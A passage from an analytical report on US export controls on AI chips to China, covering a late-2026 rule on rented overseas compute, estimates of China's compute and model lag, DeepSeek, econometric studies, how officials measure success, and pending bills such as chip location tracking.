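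The Bureau of Industry and Security said that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. This complicates the idea that the Commerce Department was trying to look tough, because an agency with that aim would normally claim the credit. The White House may have stopped trusting Commerce with the subject and wanted people to know it, or Commerce may have wanted to avoid blame from Nvidia's customers or Beijing. Reuters' account can still be partly right, since a department can hurry to publish a rule that others drafted.

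The Treasury's involvement is also consistent with a bargaining motive. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the trade talks with China in 2025, when the administration gave up the Affiliates Rule in exchange for a truce. A new control just before a summit gives a president something to trade. The licensing policy would suit that purpose, because BIS will review applications case by case and could let more data centres serve Chinese customers without repealing the new control. But nobody has produced evidence that the administration offered China such a deal, and it could have waited a week if it had mainly wanted a friendly summit.

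Domestic politics is a more likely explanation for the date. Senators from both parties were demanding action, and on December 3 the committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said "that door must be slammed shut" when speaking about chips going to China (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The rule gave the administration an answer before the hearing. The administration also used it to attack the previous government. It described the repealed system as the "Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule" and pointed out that the system had never been enforced, but did not dwell on who had decided not to enforce it.

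The rule's design is harder to explain as symbolic. Few voters will hear about its provisions on linked data centres and changes of use after export, which matter mostly to people trying to get around the rule. BIS also said the rule is meant to make it harder for Chinese companies to train advanced models on rented American chips, an aim that others can test.

The long delay is stronger evidence against the administration than the timing is. BIS had known for years that the rules did not cover remote access. It eventually acted under existing law, so the lack of a new statute cannot fully explain the wait. The Diffusion Rule was a partial attempt to address the problem, but after May 2025 the Trump administration let the rental business grow for another 18 months. Perhaps officials thought renting was harmless, useful to Nvidia, or less urgent than the trade talks. Any of these would mean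 they cared less about denial than their statements suggested, at least until Kimi K3 and Megaspeed made the loophole hard to ignore.

### The first two weeks

A data-centre owner in Malaysia needs the same licence whether officials wanted to stop Chinese developers or save their own reputations. The legal risk to lenders and suppliers is also the same either way, and they reacted quickly.

Nanos and colleagues cite a report by Chosun Biz, a South Korean business newspaper, that Nvidia had told the companies that build its AI servers to stop deliveries to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Dell and Super Micro have reportedly warned customers in the region that existing orders will not ship either. Some data-centre operators that had signed up Chinese companies are reportedly looking for buyers for their Nvidia chips, and banks have suspended lending to such projects.

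SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The total includes delayed projects that may still go ahead once BIS grants a licence. It is also a single firm's count from the first two weeks, when companies had the strongest reason to pause and ask their lawyers what the rule meant.

The rule is not responsible for all of it, either. Nvidia had just lost its chief executive for several weeks over his ties to a customer in Singapore, so it already had reason to be careful in the region. A halt to all shipments also goes further than the rule requires, since the rule exempts American companies and allows licensed sales to others. Some of this caution will fade as exporters learn what BIS will approve.

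Unlike the scandal, the November 2026 rule gives banks a date after which a borrower's main business might need a licence. That changes the value of the whole project for a data centre built around Chinese tenants. It will also affect the tenants. Jing Yang told Leong's podcast that DeepSeek and Moonshot are already limited more by compute than by money, so they can't easily replace rented chips by paying more.

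SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to adapt by training models in China and running them overseas, roughly the division the threshold encourages. Chinese companies would then need more powerful chips at home, from Huawei, Nvidia (under licence) or smugglers. The controls on rented chips could increase the demand for smuggled ones, and BIS will have to watch for that with much the same staff. It must also decide on the existing data centres' licence applications by February 17. If it approves most of them, Chinese companies could keep much of the compute they were renting before the rule.

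## What the controls have done to Chinese AI

The November 2026 rule is too recent to have affected any Chinese model, but the earlier controls have had up to four years to do so. To affect Chinese AI, a chip control first has to reduce the number or quality of the chips that Chinese companies obtain, and so the compute they can use. The shortage then has to make their models worse or limit how widely businesses and the armed forces can use them. The evidence gets weaker at each step. Researchers can count chips reasonably well, but hardly anything is public about the AI that China's armed forces run.

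### Chips and compute

Chinese companies still obtain very large numbers of AI chips. IDC's count implies that suppliers shipped about 2 million to China in the first half of 2026. Smugglers bring in more. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

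Many of the chips in China are weak, however. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on estimates by Epoch AI, says the United States has acquired 72 percent of the world's new AI compute since 2022, and 78 percent in the first half of 2026. China has about 18 percent of the chips but only about 10 percent of the compute. Epoch AI attributes the difference to China's reliance on less powerful chips and to the export controls. Its method uses customs records and relies on nearly all advanced AI chips being packaged in Taiwan, so it should track Nvidia's chips better than those Huawei makes in China.

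Two other recent estimates are similar. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (2026), puts US compute at about seven times China's, and Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts it at nine times. Wu Hequan, a Chinese engineer, describes a much smaller gap. Li (2026), in *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*, quotes him as saying that China has 21 percent of global computing capacity and the United States has 46 percent. Wu seems to be counting all computing capacity, which would include ordinary servers that the controls do not cover.

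Chinese companies rent some chips in other countries, so where chips are located is a separate question from who uses them. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were in the United States in May 2025. China's sites are also much smaller, which makes it harder to train large models there. Cottier reports in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

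The controls did not create all of this gap. The Carnegie Endowment expects the biggest American technology companies to spend about $670 billion on compute clusters in 2026, and they would probably have outspent their Chinese rivals under any export policy.

The difference between China's share of chips and its share of compute gives a rough idea of how much the controls contributed. If there were 100 chips in the world, providing 100 units of compute in total, China's 18 would provide 10 units, or 0.56 each, and the other 82 would provide 90 units, or 1.1 each. If China's 18 chips were as good as everyone else's, they would provide about 20 units, so their lower quality has roughly halved China's compute.

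That figure is only a guess at the effect of the controls. Without them, Chinese companies might have bought more and better chips, which would make the true loss larger. But better chips also cost more, and Beijing has its own reasons for steering buyers towards Huawei.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Most of the best Chinese models are "open-weight", meaning their developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Researchers usually estimate China's position by measuring how far these models trail the best closed models, which are American.

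Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compares models using an index of test results from the company Artificial Analysis. He takes an open-weight model's score and finds the first publicly available closed model that reached it. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. This lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4, and it will grow daily until somebody publishes a better open-weight model.

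China is further behind in cybersecurity. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the best open-weight model in October 2026 on an Epoch AI index of hacking skills. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the previous version, GLM-5.2, performed about as well as an American model four months older on narrow tasks, and one seven months older on longer simulated attacks. The American government's testing centre, CAISI, also found that GLM-5.2 was significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

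| What the estimate covers | Lag | Date |
|---|---|---|
| General benchmarks (Raschka) | 93 days | December 2026 |
| General benchmarks, average since January (Epoch AI) | 4 months | May 2026 |
| Overall lead of American laboratories (Wang) | 6 to 9 months | November 2026 |
| Cybersecurity (Barry) | 6 to 7 months | October 2026 |
| Cybersecurity (AISI) | 4 to 7 months | July 2026 |

The three-month figure probably understates how far the Chinese models trail, because developers can tune a model to do well on published test questions. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on nine public benchmarks and eight private ones, whose questions have not been released. Open models trailed by roughly four to six months on the public tests and eight to ten months on the private ones. Raschka also points out that companies may have had unreleased models with the same scores earlier, so the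 gap between the laboratories could be larger than the gap between their products.

Companies' own claims are even less reliable. Moonshot said that Kimi K3, released in July 2026, was comparable to the best American models. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, Chris McGuire accepts that it was probably the most capable Chinese model, but counters the comparison with a joint American and British government assessment.

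### Why a lag is not an effect

None of these figures measures the effect of the controls, because that depends on where Chinese models would be without them. The observed three-month lag is consistent with very different effects. If Chinese models would otherwise be level with American ones, the controls account for the whole lag. If they would be three months behind anyway, the controls have had no effect on their quality. If they would be six months ahead by now, the controls have set them back nine months.

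Amazon's Ergo shows how much a lag can depend on things other than access to chips. It is the best American open-weight model, and Amazon can buy any chip it likes. By Raschka's method, Ergo was 175 days behind the closed models when its weights came out on December 1, nearly three times Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag at release. Strategy and researchers' skill presumably affect Amazon's lag, as they do Moonshot's.

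The trend over time doesn't settle the question either. By Raschka's count, the lag shrank from 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 to 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average lag at around three months in October 2025 and four months the following May, which Epoch AI compares to the distance between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Even if the lag were clearly shrinking, it might have shrunk faster with better chips.

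### Turning lost compute into lost time

A simple formula shows what a given loss of compute could mean. Suppose that China's compute would have grown by a factor of g each year without the controls, and that the controls divide it by k. China then reaches any given level of compute late, once growth has made up for the factor k. If the delay is d years,

g^d = k, so d = ln k / ln g

where ln is the natural logarithm. You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. With g = 2.5 and k = 4, the delay is 1.39 / 0.92, or about 1.5 years.

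The estimated delay depends on the growth rate used. Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the total stock of AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, the same fourfold loss causes a delay of 1.2 years. Faster growth shortens the delay, but it also means that a country one year behind has a smaller fraction of the leader's compute.

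The quality of China's chips gives a rough estimate of k = 2, which implies a hardware delay of about nine months. Using the American lead in compute, a factor of seven, as k would give a delay of more than two years, but that would be a mistake because it assumes China would have matched the United States without the controls.

The formula also assumes that the controls reduce China's compute by the same proportion every year. If they also slow its growth, k rises and the delay lengthens. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) suggests that the controls may hurt more as developers need larger clusters. It estimates that China might need 300,000 Huawei Ascend 910C chips to match 100,000 Nvidia B200s, along with more electricity and more engineering to make the chips work together.

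### How Chinese developers can shorten the delay

A delay in hardware becomes a shorter delay in models because developers keep finding ways to get the same result from less compute. If efficiency improves by a factor of h each year, useful compute grows by a factor of g × h, and the delay falls to ln k / ln (g × h). The table assumes that efficiency triples each year in both countries.

| Loss of compute | Delay in hardware | Delay in models with tripling efficiency |
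|---|---|---|
| k = 4 | 18 months | 8 months |
| k = 2 | 9 months | 4 months |

Chinese developers gain even more if the shortage leads them to methods that their rivals lack. In 2025 Tencent's president told investors that the company had "ample high-end chips" for several more rounds of training. Gradient Flow's *Why AI Efficiency Outruns Hardware Shortages* credits this to software that got more out of smaller clusters. But if a Chinese company publishes such a method, American companies can use it on their much larger clusters.

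Smuggled and rented chips reduce k. Grunewald estimates that they make up almost half of China's AI compute, which would mean they nearly double the compute it would otherwise have. If so, a fourfold loss calculated only from legal sales and Chinese production would really be about twofold, and the delay in models would fall from eight months to four. The November 2026 rule could lengthen the delay again by making chips harder to rent.

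Four months is close to the lag researchers observe, but the match is weak evidence because the assumptions are rough and the lag has other causes.

Learning from American models is harder to fit into the formula. In *distillation*, a developer asks a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The stronger model's developer has already made the discoveries, so the follower can catch up with much less compute. Anthropic says that Chinese rivals are rapidly closing the gap by distilling models without permission (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). If so, the lag partly reflects how quickly Chinese developers can copy a model after its release, and chip controls could be hurting their own research without lengthening the lag much.

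Anthropic competes with these companies and was arguing for tighter export controls, so it has an interest in this explanation. The Chinese commentary *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) offers Kimi K3.1 Pro as a counterexample, because Moonshot improved it after American companies had strengthened their defences against distillation. Moonshot attributes Kimi K3's gains to original changes in the model's design. These points weaken the claim that Chinese models depend entirely on copying, but Moonshot could have designed a better model and also trained it on American models' answers, which it might have collected before the defences improved.

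Distillation can bring a follower close to the leader but, unlike extra chips, it is much less help in getting ahead. A country that relied on distillation would tend to stay a few months behind, however fast the leader moved.

### DeepSeek

DeepSeek is the best-known evidence for both sides. Its V3 model and its reasoning model R1, which it released in January 2025, convinced many people that the controls had failed. Epoch AI describes R1 as rivalling OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost.

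DeepSeek gave a very low cost for V3, $5.6 million, which covers only the final training run and leaves out salaries and earlier experiments. The run used about 2,000 chips for just under two months, or roughly 2.8 million chip-hours, which DeepSeek priced at a notional rent of $2 an hour. Buying 2,000 chips at, say, $30,000 each would have cost $60 million.

Those who think the controls failed can point out that if 2,000 chips are enough to train a model near the frontier, it is almost impossible to prevent a cluster that size, and smugglers can supply several companies without anyone noticing. They can also argue that DeepSeek became a stronger competitor because the controls led it to use computing power more efficiently.

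Defenders reply that DeepSeek used more powerful chips than the controls were supposed to leave it with. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) say in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* that V3 and R1 relied on Nvidia's H800. The H800's processor was hardly weaker than the banned H100's, so DeepSeek's success is mainly evidence about the loophole in the 2022 rule.

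DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem," as quoted in AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025). After R1 came out, DeepSeek had to restrict access to the paid service that lets other companies' software use its models, presumably because it had too few chips to meet demand.

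The two readings are more compatible than their supporters admit. A shortage can force a company to be efficient and still limit what it can build, and nobody knows what Liang's team would have built with ten times as many chips. The case shows fairly clearly that the controls as they stood in 2022 and 2023 could not keep a talented team from training one very good model. It also suggests that serving the model to millions of people was harder.

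### Using AI across the economy and the armed forces

Running models also takes compute, so a chip shortage could limit the use of AI even if it barely affected the best models. AI Frontiers finds this more likely than a large effect on model quality. It cites Wang Qi, a Tencent Cloud executive, who suggested in 2025 that a lack of advanced chips could slow adoption or raise its cost. Tencent's president made his confident remark about training that same year. Both men could be right, because a company can have enough chips to train its models but too few to serve all its customers.

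But AI Frontiers also cites media reports from 2025 that up to 80 percent of China's AI chips may have been idle. State-owned companies had built many data centres and managed them badly, and a badly run site in a remote province can't replace a large, reliable cluster. AI Frontiers suggests that the controls may have encouraged waste by convincing officials that chips were important and prompting state firms to buy some they didn't need, though it calls the evidence weak.

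Chinese use of AI is growing very fast even under the controls. Li's article cites a forecast by the China Telecom Research Institute that China's models will process 100 quadrillion tokens in 2026 and more than 35 quintillion in 2030, a 350-fold increase. The forecast can't show how many more tokens Chinese companies would process with better chips.

Some valuable uses of AI need relatively little compute, such as inspecting parts on a production line. Chan (2026), a Brookings researcher, told a House committee that Chinese policymakers want to apply AI in practice and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things a person can. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes Chinese developers' interest in other kinds of progress partly to the constraints on the industry and partly to Beijing's policy. Zhou (2026), in *US Think Tank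 Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms*, interprets an American survey as showing that China's AI is strong in physical applications such as robotics and manufacturing. If the chip shortage pushed developers towards uses like these, it may have changed what Chinese AI is good at as well as how much of it there is.

The effect is clearer outside China. According to AI Frontiers, Huawei's shortage of chips made it a negligible supplier of AI computing abroad, and the one deal it could find in mid-2025 was for 3,000 chips in Malaysia, which the Malaysian government later retracted. It is easier to imagine what would have happened in these markets without the controls, because Huawei already sells a lot of other equipment there.

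There is very little evidence of how the controls have affected China's armed forces. BIS justified the 2022 rule mainly by military danger, so its official purpose is also the hardest for outsiders to check. If the armed forces need only a small part of China's compute, the government can protect them from a national shortage by giving them the best chips first and leaving civilian companies with less. The controls could still weaken the armed forces indirectly, by slowing the commercial research they draw on or by leaving China with less compute to divert in a war. Both effects would be hard to see in peacetime.

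### Econometric studies

Economists have tried to estimate statistically what would have happened without the controls, mostly by studying trade and companies. In *Throwing sand in the chips*, a working paper from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026) examine monthly exports of 32 kinds of chips, machines and materials from the United States, the European Union and five Asian economies between January 2017 and August 2024. They use a difference-in-differences design to compare exports affected by four rounds of American controls with exports of other products and to other destinations. They also adjust for anything that affected all trade between two places in a given month.

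Bonnet and colleagues estimate that the controls reduced American chip exports to China by 21 percent. They find no statistically significant effect on American exports of chipmaking equipment. Other exporters' equipment sales to China rose by 66 percent on average, or about $11.5 billion a year. The increase was 139 percent for the European Union and 65 percent for Japan. They conclude that China adjusted its imports in response to the controls, and that Washington's decision to act alone had unintended consequences.

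Some of that increase was probably stockpiling. It became visible about eight months after a new round of controls. For the October 2022 round, that was June 2023, when Chinese factories were stocking up just before the Japanese and Dutch controls took effect. But Bonnet and colleagues find that the increase persisted, so stockpiling may not explain all of it.

The 21 percent fall is only indirect evidence about AI, because the trade categories are broad and most of Nvidia's chips don't count as American exports. The fall in Taiwan's sales of chips and equipment to China may be more relevant. Taiwan was the only other exporter whose sales fell. The data end before the controls on memory and the H20.

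Bonnet and colleagues also summarise two studies of companies. Crosignani and colleagues found that American suppliers tended to drop Chinese customers that came under the controls, and that the suppliers then lost profits, market value and jobs while the Chinese companies reorganised their supply chains. The other study found that Chinese companies that were hit by the controls and had relied on American imports became more innovative, while their American suppliers became less innovative. Both results support the critics, but companies can become more innovative without making better products. A company that has to design its own replacement for an American part will do more research than before, and may still end up with a worse part.

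To study open models, Jin and colleagues counted how often developers on GitHub, a website for sharing software, made their own copies of projects related to language models. Around major American policy events, weekly copies per project rose by 0.143 for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for those associated with the United States. The difference is one extra copy per project about every eight weeks. It was largest around the export controls that directly limited access to compute.

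Jin and colleagues also found that after the 2022 controls, Chinese researchers shifted their attention towards efficiency, including compressing models and running them more cheaply. This is a plausible response to a shortage, but they report an association and do not claim to have shown that the controls caused the shift. Chinese policy already favoured open-source software before the controls, and language models became popular everywhere in the years after 2022. A popular Chinese model released in the same weeks as an American rule would produce a similar pattern.

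### Where the two sides disagree

Defenders of the controls have their best evidence on hardware. Feith, of the Hudson Institute, argues that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best and that the ratio could reach 17 by 2027. He attributes a significant part of this gap to the controls. AI Frontiers describes a counterfactual in which SMIC received its first EUV machine in 2019, bought many more, and became the world's second-largest maker of advanced AI chips. Smuggled chips cost more and are harder to get, so smuggling doesn't refute the defenders' case. An expert quoted in The Cipher Brief says the controls still "impose a large differential cost" on Chinese AI.

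On this view, a country whose models are only slightly ahead can still have a large advantage. Parrack argues that more compute lets a country run more AI researchers and experiments at once, and more AI workers in its economy and armed forces. RAND likewise thinks that trying to prevent parity between models misses the more important advantage, which is how many AI workers each country can run, since one country might be able to run ten times as many copies of an equally good model.

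The strongest evidence for critics of the controls comes from Chinese models. After four years of controls, the best Chinese model is about three months behind on general tests, and anyone can download it. Brookings cites GLM-5, from the company now known as Z.ai, as a model that is competitive at coding and relied entirely on Chinese chips. Brookings also argues that the controls shut American suppliers out of a huge market and leave it to Chinese suppliers. The company studies report harm to American research as well, and Jin and colleagues raise the possibility that containment helped produce a more open and resilient Chinese industry.

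Better data could settle part of this dispute. Nobody has a firm estimate of k, and estimates of smuggled and rented compute differ widely. It is unclear how far Chinese models would fall behind if their developers couldn't learn from American ones. The two sides also disagree about whether Huawei will catch up or fall further back, and sales and test results over the next few years will show which side is right.

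The United States has a large lead in compute but only a small lead in models. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* suggests that this is because a country's total compute matters less than the amount in its largest project. By its figures, the United States has five times China's compute but divides it among many companies, with Google holding about 15 percent of the world's total and OpenAI 5 to 10 percent. China could therefore stay close by concentrating its compute. But DeepSeek had barely 1 percent, so China's compute was also divided among companies. Distillation and efficiency probably do more than concentration to explain why China's lag has been small so far.

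The rest of the dispute is about the goal of the controls, so no estimate of k would settle it. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the controls are really about the pursuit of advanced AI that needs exponentially growing compute. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces them to the same concern, but objects that the advantages China was supposed to gain by reaching AGI first were never specified. Brookings supports looser controls only if superintelligence, meaning AI far better than any person, is not imminent.

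Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) places recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones, at the centre of the current debate. If that process is close, a lead of a few months and several times the compute could grow much larger, so even a four-month delay matters a great deal. If AI instead spreads gradually, like earlier technologies, that delay matters less than who sells the chips.

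The evidence supports the defenders on compute and, so far, the critics on the quality of the best models. The controls have probably cut China's compute to around half of what it would otherwise be, and may have set its models back by some months. They have had some success in limiting the chips China has to run its models, but have failed to keep it from having a model close to America's.

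## How officials and Congress judge success

Outsiders disagree about the goal of the controls, but the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 limits which goals officials can choose. It lists what they must weigh and requires a yearly report on the results. The Act has not produced an agreed test of success, and officials have judged the controls by at least five different standards.

### What the law requires

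The policy statement in the U.S. Code allows officials to use export controls only after "full consideration" of the effect on the American economy, and only as far as necessary. A security control must restrict goods that would contribute significantly to another country's military potential in a way that would harm American security. Officials must also continually evaluate how controls affect American technological leadership, which, according to the statement, requires American companies to be competitive in global markets.

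The Act's provision on *foreign availability* is the closest it comes to a test of effectiveness. If a buyer can get the same product from another country, an American ban mostly shifts the sale to a foreign company. The Act therefore states that unilateral controls on "items widely available from foreign sources" are generally less effective, and that officials should use them only to protect specific security and foreign policy interests.

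The 2022 chip rule met this test easily because Nvidia had almost the whole Chinese market. Chinese suppliers now sell more than half the AI chips in China, so the result is less clear and depends on whether officials count any AI chip or only those of similar quality. If any chip counts, it could be argued that AI chips are now widely available in China, which would make the country's progress towards self-sufficiency a reason to drop the controls. But chips as good as the H200 are still scarce there.

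BIS asks companies to volunteer evidence on foreign availability. PRIA's *Commerce Seeks Info on Foreign Goods for Export Tweaks* reports that the bureau expects only two responses, each taking 255 hours to prepare. A company that responded would do all the work itself but share any benefit with its competitors.

A bigger weakness of the Act is that it supports almost any standard of success. Officials who want a large American lead can cite the passage on leadership, and those who want Nvidia to keep its Chinese customers can cite the one on competitiveness. Even trading a control for rare-earth magnets might count as carrying out foreign policy, one of the listed purposes. Officials may use their powers only to further all of the Act's objectives, but the Act does not rank those objectives. It also exempts BIS's decisions from most ordinary court review, so it is mainly up to Congress to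 object if officials weigh the objectives badly.

### BIS's account of its own results

In 2007, GAO put the government's programmes for protecting critical technologies on its high-risk list. The Congressional Research Service (2018) says this was partly because the government had no systematic way to determine whether export controls were effective.

BIS had a procedure for reviewing the controls it maintained for foreign policy reasons. According to FreightWaves' *BIS reviews foreign policy-based export controls*, BIS considered whether the controls met their objective, whether other measures could do the same job, and whether it could enforce them. The answers could lack substance. In an older review of the controls on powerful computers, for example, the finding on effectiveness was that the Secretary of Commerce had determined that they achieved their purpose.

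The 2018 Act added a broader duty. The U.S. Code's *Annual report to Congress* requires the Secretary to report by the end of each year on how the controls have helped to address threats to national security and foreign policy. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025 says the controls "had a positive impact" by ensuring that sensitive goods "were not diverted to parties of concern". The bureau gives no measure of this impact and no estimate of what would have happened without the controls. The claim about diversion can be tested, and it looks wrong, because in the same report the bureau celebrates the indictment of three people for allegedly conspiring to send $2.5 billion of Super Micro servers to China.

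BIS lists its restriction of the H20 AI chip among the year's achievements but omits the government's promise, about three months later, to license the chip. In a broader claim that GAO quotes, BIS called the combination of its controls and the subsidies for American chipmaking "the most comprehensive and effective policy" for protecting security and promoting American leadership. Testing that claim would require comparing the policy with alternatives.

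Most of the figures in the annual report measure activity. Penalties rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, and BIS carried out 1,840 checks on how foreign buyers were using American goods, all but 54 of them after shipment. These figures are useful evidence of enforcement effort, although one case, against the software company Cadence, accounted for $95 million of the $108 million in civil penalties. They are weaker evidence of effect, because penalties can rise when officials catch a larger share of offenders or when violations become more common.

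Even simple measures of activity can mislead. BIS says it took an average of 62 days to process a licence application in 2025, about the same as the year before. But Timura and Toussaint say in *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up* (2026) that processing times had reached their highest level in more than 30 years. The two claims may rest on different measures. An average for completed applications leaves out those still pending, so an agency can keep it low by setting difficult cases aside.

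BIS also reports adding 142 names to the Entity List in 2025. CSIS's *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026) finds that BIS added none from October 2025 until at least late June 2026, after averaging one round of additions every 35 days from 2018 to 2024. An outdated list is easier to evade because a Chinese company can set up a new, unlisted firm. BIS is more candid about US allies, conceding that their controls on chipmaking equipment still do not match America's.

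### Five yardsticks

Officials have judged the controls by several standards. In a 2022 speech, Jake Sullivan set the size of the American lead as one standard. In its rule that year, BIS set another, which was what the controls deny China's armed forces. Officials have also judged the controls by the time gained. When Howard Lutnick defended the H20 sales, he used two others on the same day, Nvidia's share of the Chinese market and what Beijing offers in trade talks.

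The same fact can count as success under one of these standards and failure under another. In early December 2026, the best Chinese model was about three months behind the best American ones on general tests.

| Yardstick | Verdict on a Chinese model three months behind |
|---|---|
| American lead | Failure if officials compare models; success if they compare compute |
| Military denial | Unclear until someone knows how widely the armed forces can use it |
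| Time gained | Success if it would have appeared earlier without the controls |
| Nvidia's market share | Success if the developer used Nvidia chips; failure if it used Huawei's |
| Trade concessions | Little direct bearing, though China may offer less for chips if it can do well without them |

The market-share standard is the oddest, because under it the policy succeeds when a Chinese company trains an excellent model on American chips and fails when one trains a mediocre model on Chinese chips. Officials could therefore report success while the capability that worried them in 2022 kept growing.

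The trade standard also conflicts with the aim of denying technology. Timura and Toussaint estimate that the Affiliates Rule brought tens of thousands of additional parties under the controls in late 2025, before BIS suspended it. The rule succeeded within weeks for an official who wanted a truce, but it was useful only until the truce for one who wanted to keep American technology from those firms.

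The H200 policy shows how an official could choose the standard for success after seeing the result. The administration wanted to sell the chip to China to make it dependent on US technology, but Beijing kept most of the chips out. The policy failed by the administration's own standard, though someone who wanted to deny China the chips could welcome the result.

### Gina Raimondo's "speed bumps"

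In December 2024, during her last weeks as commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo told the Wall Street Journal that trying to hold China back was "a fool's errand". She called export controls "speed bumps" and said that American investment and innovation mattered more. BIS, which she oversaw, had published controls on memory and 140 Chinese companies earlier that month, so her remark could sound like an admission that the controls were merely symbolic.

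It is better evidence of a modest practical aim. A speed bump works if it slows cars, even though they all get past. An official who only wanted to send a message would have no reason to care how much China slowed. Her ambition does seem to have shrunk, since CSIS quotes her as saying the 2022 rules were meant "to prevent China from getting to the next step".

Raimondo had reasons to play down the controls. She had spent much of her term distributing subsidies to US chip factories, and emphasizing innovation over the controls made that work look more important. Huawei's 2023 phone had also embarrassed her department, which made a lower goal convenient. Almost any control can be credited with some delay, so her standard would be testable only if she had said which technology the controls should delay and for how long.

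Her Republican critics also wanted to delay China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee (2024) argued that a policy of only running faster than China would fail, because China subsidises its industries and steals technology. It wanted the United States to invest in innovation "while denying and delaying" China's access. She and her critics disagreed mostly about how much the controls could add to what investment achieved.

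### Why a stance can be enough for Congress

Members of Congress can benefit from a policy without knowing whether it works. The political scientist David Mayhew explained why in *Congress: The Electoral Connection* (1974), which assumes for simplicity that members want only to be re-elected. One way to win votes is *credit claiming*, which means persuading voters that the member personally brought about something they like, and so requires a plausible result. Another is *position-taking*, which means making public statements that please voters, whether or not the statements lead to any result.

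A senator who demands an end to chip smuggling can therefore win approval even if smuggling continues. Unlike the president in Whang's equation, a single legislator loses almost nothing by seeking that approval, because voters rarely blame one of 535 members for a failed policy.

Export controls on China suit position-taking well. Steinfeld (2025) describes them as politically popular and unlikely to change direction, but argues that in many ways they fail, or risk failing, to achieve their own objectives. If a policy stays popular regardless of its results, its supporters have little electoral reason to check whether it works.

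Members of Congress who want results also have to make speeches, so speeches alone don't distinguish them from members who only want attention. It helps to look for work that few voters notice, such as solving technical problems, finding money for enforcement and getting a bill through its last stages.

### The bills of 2025 and 2026

| Bill | Practical case | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Location checks could reveal smuggled chips | Under consideration for the 2027 defence bill in November 2026 |
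| AI OVERWATCH Act | Congress could stop sales that an administration approves for trade reasons | In the Senate's defence bill since July 2026 |
| Remote Access Security Act | BIS would have clearer authority over rented compute | Passed the House; not yet law |
| MATCH Act | Allies would have to close gaps in the controls on chipmaking machines | Before Congress in December 2026 |
| Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency Act | Congress would get regular information on licensing | Law since August 2025 |
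| Four bills on licensing, compliance and competition | BIS could run the licensing system better | Approved in a House committee in April 2026 |

The annual defence bill matters because Congress passes one every year, while most separate bills never become law. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January will have to start again. *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (Reuters, 2026) reported on November 10 that three chip measures were candidates for inclusion in the defence bill. But the House and Senate write separate versions, and negotiators can drop a provision from the final text. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the two versions. In 2025, negotiators dropped the GAIN AI Act after its sponsors had already benefited from getting it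 through the Senate.

The Chip Security Act is the best test of position-taking because it proposes a specific technical remedy. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) says the draft would require sellers to track chips through inspections, company attestations or "pings", in which a chip answers a signal from a server at a known location. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the answer arrives after t milliseconds, the chip can be no farther away than

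d = 200 × t / 2

kilometres. The division by two is there because the signal has to go out and come back. An answer after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,000 kilometres. A smuggler can delay the answer but can't speed it up, so a chip in Shanghai could not pass for one in Singapore, about 3,800 kilometres away, provided that nobody can forge its reply.

Tang and Tran report that early versions of location checks can place a chip only to within a few hundred miles, so a chip near a border could be on either side. Members of their working group did not expect the checks to stop smuggling alone, but thought they could show officials where to look. That would help an agency with few inspectors. However, in February 2026 Nvidia's location software seemed to work only on Blackwell-class chips, and no new requirement would help much with older chips already in China.

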